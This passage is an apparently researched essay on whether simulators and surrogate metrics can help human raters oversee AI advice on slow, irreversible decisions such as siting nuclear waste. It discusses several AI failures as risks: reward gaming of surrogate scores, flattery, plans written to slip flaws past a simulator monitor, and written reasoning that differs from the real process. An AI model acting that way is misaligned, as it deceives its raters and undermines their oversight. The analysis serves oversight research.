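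This exception is a problem for anyone who rates advice, because a flattering chatbot differs from a helpful one mainly in quality. Early satisfaction may therefore be misleading in the comparison that developers care about.

Surrogates are also easy to game. One workshop participant described a metric that counts who is still active after seven days. In past experiments it might predict activity after 60 days, but a company can raise it by sending everyone a notification every seven days, and then it no longer predicts 60-day activity. Similarly, a chatbot trained on a score that depended on employment after 18 months might learn to tell people to take any job at all.

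Old records can mislead even when nobody is gaming them. People with a lot of free time may use a service heavily now and stay with it for years, so heavy use predicts loyalty without causing it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this can hide cases where short-term engagement rises but long-term retention falls. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments, though even a few are very useful. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers ran such a check by waiting for 18 months of revenue data and comparing the real effect with the surrogate index's prediction. After the first month of data, they couldn't tell the two apart.

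### The case for pessimism

A developer can therefore validate a simulator when enough real outcomes exist, and can sometimes stretch early outcomes to cover later ones. A pessimist can accept all this and still argue that it leaves out the cases that matter:

1. Human oversight matters most where raters can't judge an output without help.
2. These cases tend to be new, slow to play out, irreversible or contested.
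3. A developer can validate a simulator only where outcomes are frequent and soon known.
4. So no developer can validate a simulator for the cases where oversight matters most.
5. A rater shouldn't rely on a simulator that nobody has validated.
6. So simulation is no help where oversight matters most.

Choosing a waste site fits this description. Nobody has 10,000 years of results from similar sites, a leak may be impossible to reverse, and people who live nearby may disagree with the government about which risks are acceptable.

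The opening premise also needs some qualification, because the importance of oversight depends partly on how many people an output affects. If raters slightly prefer the worse of two replies about headaches, a chatbot may go on to give that reply to millions of people. The total harm could exceed that of one bad government decision, and the developer would have plenty of outcomes to learn from. The pessimist can answer that society can notice and correct a recurring mistake, while a leaking repository may allow no second attempt. That seems right, but it makes irreversibility the main concern rather than the difficulty of judging.

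### Hard to judge but quick to check

An outcome can be hard to judge in advance even when it wouldn't take long to observe. The specialists who compared pairs of AI research methods did no better than guessing, although anyone with the right computers could have run the experiments. In medicine, a rater may have no idea what a patient will do after reading a reply, even though the patient decides within minutes.

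A pessimist could reasonably reply that when the real outcome is quick and easy to get, the developer should show the rater that instead of a simulation. APEL does this when it runs a database query rather than predicting the result. On this view, developers don't need simulation in the cases where they can validate it, and they shouldn't trust it in any others.

But many outcomes fall between these extremes, because a developer can observe some of them but not all. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 pairs of research ideas to compare and can test only a random 400. If the simulator picks the better idea in 70% of those 400, its accuracy across all the pairs is probably between 65% and 75%. The laboratory can then decide whether that is good enough for the other 9,600. Simulation is most clearly worthwhile in this middle group, which probably includes a good deal of medical guidance and research,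 and some business decisions.

The cases where simulation can be trusted don't include waste sites or anything else for which nobody can collect a sample. Contested decisions raise a separate problem, because even a perfectly validated simulator wouldn't settle a disagreement about values.

### Carrying a ranking over to new cases

There is some reason to hope that success in one kind of case is evidence about another, which would make the pessimist's third premise too strong. A simulator can rank two outputs correctly even if it gets both outcomes wrong, as long as its errors affect both alike. At the workshop, participants from two organisations said that surrogates they had built from ordinary user records led to much the same launch decisions as the long-term results, even though such surrogates are probably biased. In AI research, records of past experiments on one set-up improved predictions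 about other set-ups.

The workshop participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for experiments of the same class. A surrogate that works for changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to a ranking algorithm. One participant, though, thought that broader measures could cover several classes. Sigerson and colleagues suggest reconciling these views by asking whether two experiments affect people through the same mechanism.

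A simulator's record on one kind of prediction can be a guide to another if both depend on the same things. A simulator that has proved good at predicting whether patients understand a doctor's instructions may well predict whether residents will understand an evacuation notice, because both depend on how people read under stress. That record would give no reason to trust its predictions about whether the rock at a waste site will stay dry.

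The pessimist can add that evidence is scarcest where it would be most useful. Companies usually end an experiment early if a change is obviously harmful, so they have more long-term data on good changes than on bad ones. Similarly, no developer would let people follow apparently dangerous advice for five years to see how it turned out. The simulator would therefore have been tested mostly on fairly safe advice, and raters would be using it to judge advice that might not be safe.

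The pessimist is mostly right on this point. If simulation has a good record with everyday decisions, a shared mechanism can justify extending trust modestly to predictions about similar cases, but not to predictions about unprecedented ones.

### Looking for failures that nobody had considered

A rater can use a simulation as a source of questions without believing it, but the pessimist's fifth premise assumes that she uses it by believing it. Suppose that in one simulated future, people 400 years from now have lost the records of the waste site and drill through it for water. The rater can look up whether there is drinkable water under either site and check whether each reply deals with the danger of lost records.

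Oreskes and colleagues recommend a similar use. They think models are valuable mainly for guiding further study, by exploring "what if" questions and showing where more data are needed. They consider models most useful for challenging an existing belief and least trustworthy for confirming one. One example of such a challenge is the simulated users who got health chatbots to withdraw good advice by playing down their symptoms.

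A simulator can invent a disaster for any plan, so someone has to check which of the predicted problems are real. If only one in 20 is real and each check takes ten minutes, finding a real problem takes 200 minutes on average. That is far too slow for rating thousands of chatbot replies a day, but easily manageable when deciding where to put nuclear waste. This use of simulation therefore suits rare, high-stakes decisions, where the pessimist says simulation can't help.

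The pessimist's best answer is that when the search finds nothing, the rater usually can't tell how reassuring that is, because she doesn't know what share of flaws the simulator exposes. Suppose half of all plans contain a serious hidden flaw. If the simulator exposes 60% of such flaws and finds none in a particular plan, the chance that the plan has one falls from 50% to 29%. If it exposes only 10% of them, the chance falls only to 47%.

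A developer could estimate the figure by having experts take 50 sound plans, hide one serious mistake in each, and count how many the simulations expose. If the simulator exposed 30, its true detection rate for mistakes of this kind would probably lie between about 46% and 74%. The developer would have the result within days, however long the plans would take to carry out. But experts can plant only the kinds of mistake they can think of, so the result is weak evidence about the surprises that worry the pessimist most.

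If a developer rewards an AI system whenever the simulator finds no flaw in its plans, the system may learn to write plans with flaws that the simulator misses. It would be safer to keep at least one simulator out of training and use it only to examine the finished plans.

### Checking what can be checked

Most answers to difficult questions also contain parts that don't require a forecast. Oreskes and colleagues accept that people can verify the purely mathematical parts of a model, even when the model as a whole describes an open system. A reply about waste sites might include a calculation of the heat the waste gives off, citations of drilling results, and a claim about what the law requires. An expert can redo the calculation and look up the rest.

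Suppose a recommendation depends on ten independent claims, all of which have to be true. Nine each have a 90% chance of being true, and the last, that the rock will stay dry for 10,000 years, has a 50% chance. The recommendation then has only a 19% chance of being sound. If an expert confirms the nine ordinary claims, this rises to 50%. If she finds one is false, she can reject the recommendation without predicting the distant future.

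But more checking cannot raise the figure above 50%, and the pessimist can point out that the claim nobody can check is often the decisive one. If raters reliably catch errors in the checkable parts, training will remove those errors and leave the ones raters can't check.

Sometimes a rater can favour a reply that depends less on the uncheckable claim. For example, one reply might recommend sealing the site immediately, and another keeping the waste retrievable for the first 100 years while engineers monitor the rock. The second gives people a chance to discover a mistake while they can still correct it. But somebody has to guard and pay for an open site, and slow leaks might appear only after it closes.

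The pessimist is therefore right to object to using a simulator to predict which of two unprecedented plans will turn out better. But the objection doesn't apply to using one to find things that a rater can then check for herself, and the pessimist overlooks difficult cases in which a developer can observe a sample of real outcomes.

### Judging the reasoning

When nobody can support a simulation and the checkable parts don't settle the question, raters can still judge how an AI system reached its answer. The research organisation Ought (2022) made an early case for this in a post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. The post distinguishes *outcome-based* systems, trained on final results, from *process-based* systems, which work through steps people can understand and supervise directly. Ought argues that process-based systems suit tasks whose outcomes aren't available, such as long-range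 forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, and that they have less opportunity to game a measure of success.

One of its examples is an AI business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from the profits that followed its decisions, while a process-based one learns to imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor with AI tools for examining them thoroughly. Ought also describes a compromise in which a black-box predictor chooses between several actions that look about equally good to the supervisor. A biased simulator can do much less harm in this role, because it can only pick among options that a person has already found reasonable.

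Some experiments support judging steps. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, feedback on each step of solutions to mathematics problems led to significantly more correct final answers than feedback on the final answers themselves. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training a model to judge final answers also makes it better at checking individual steps. The benefit was larger in mathematics than in tasks where an AI agent takes a series of actions.

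This evidence has the familiar weakness of coming mostly from a subject in which people can check both the steps and the answers. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning may be completely readable even though only a human expert or a formal proof checker can tell whether each step is valid. For a waste site, one of the steps might be "the rock will stay dry", and the rater would again be judging a prediction. Experts could save time by checking only every fifth step, but they would still need to know what a correct step looks like.

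A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. *GroundEval* (2026) avoids relying on written reasoning by scoring what an AI agent observably did, such as which records it used and whether it had permission to see them. A rater assessing the waste site could similarly check whether the system opened the drilling reports it cites, searched for evidence against its preferred site, and ran the calculation it describes, though a system could do all of this and still choose the wrong site.

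Judging reasoning also means relying on foresight feedback again, which brings back the danger that RLHS was meant to remove. Training will reward steps that sound sensible to raters, whether or not they are. A separate expert who looks for mistakes in the argument may reduce this danger, especially if the expert doesn't know which answer the AI system or the government prefers.
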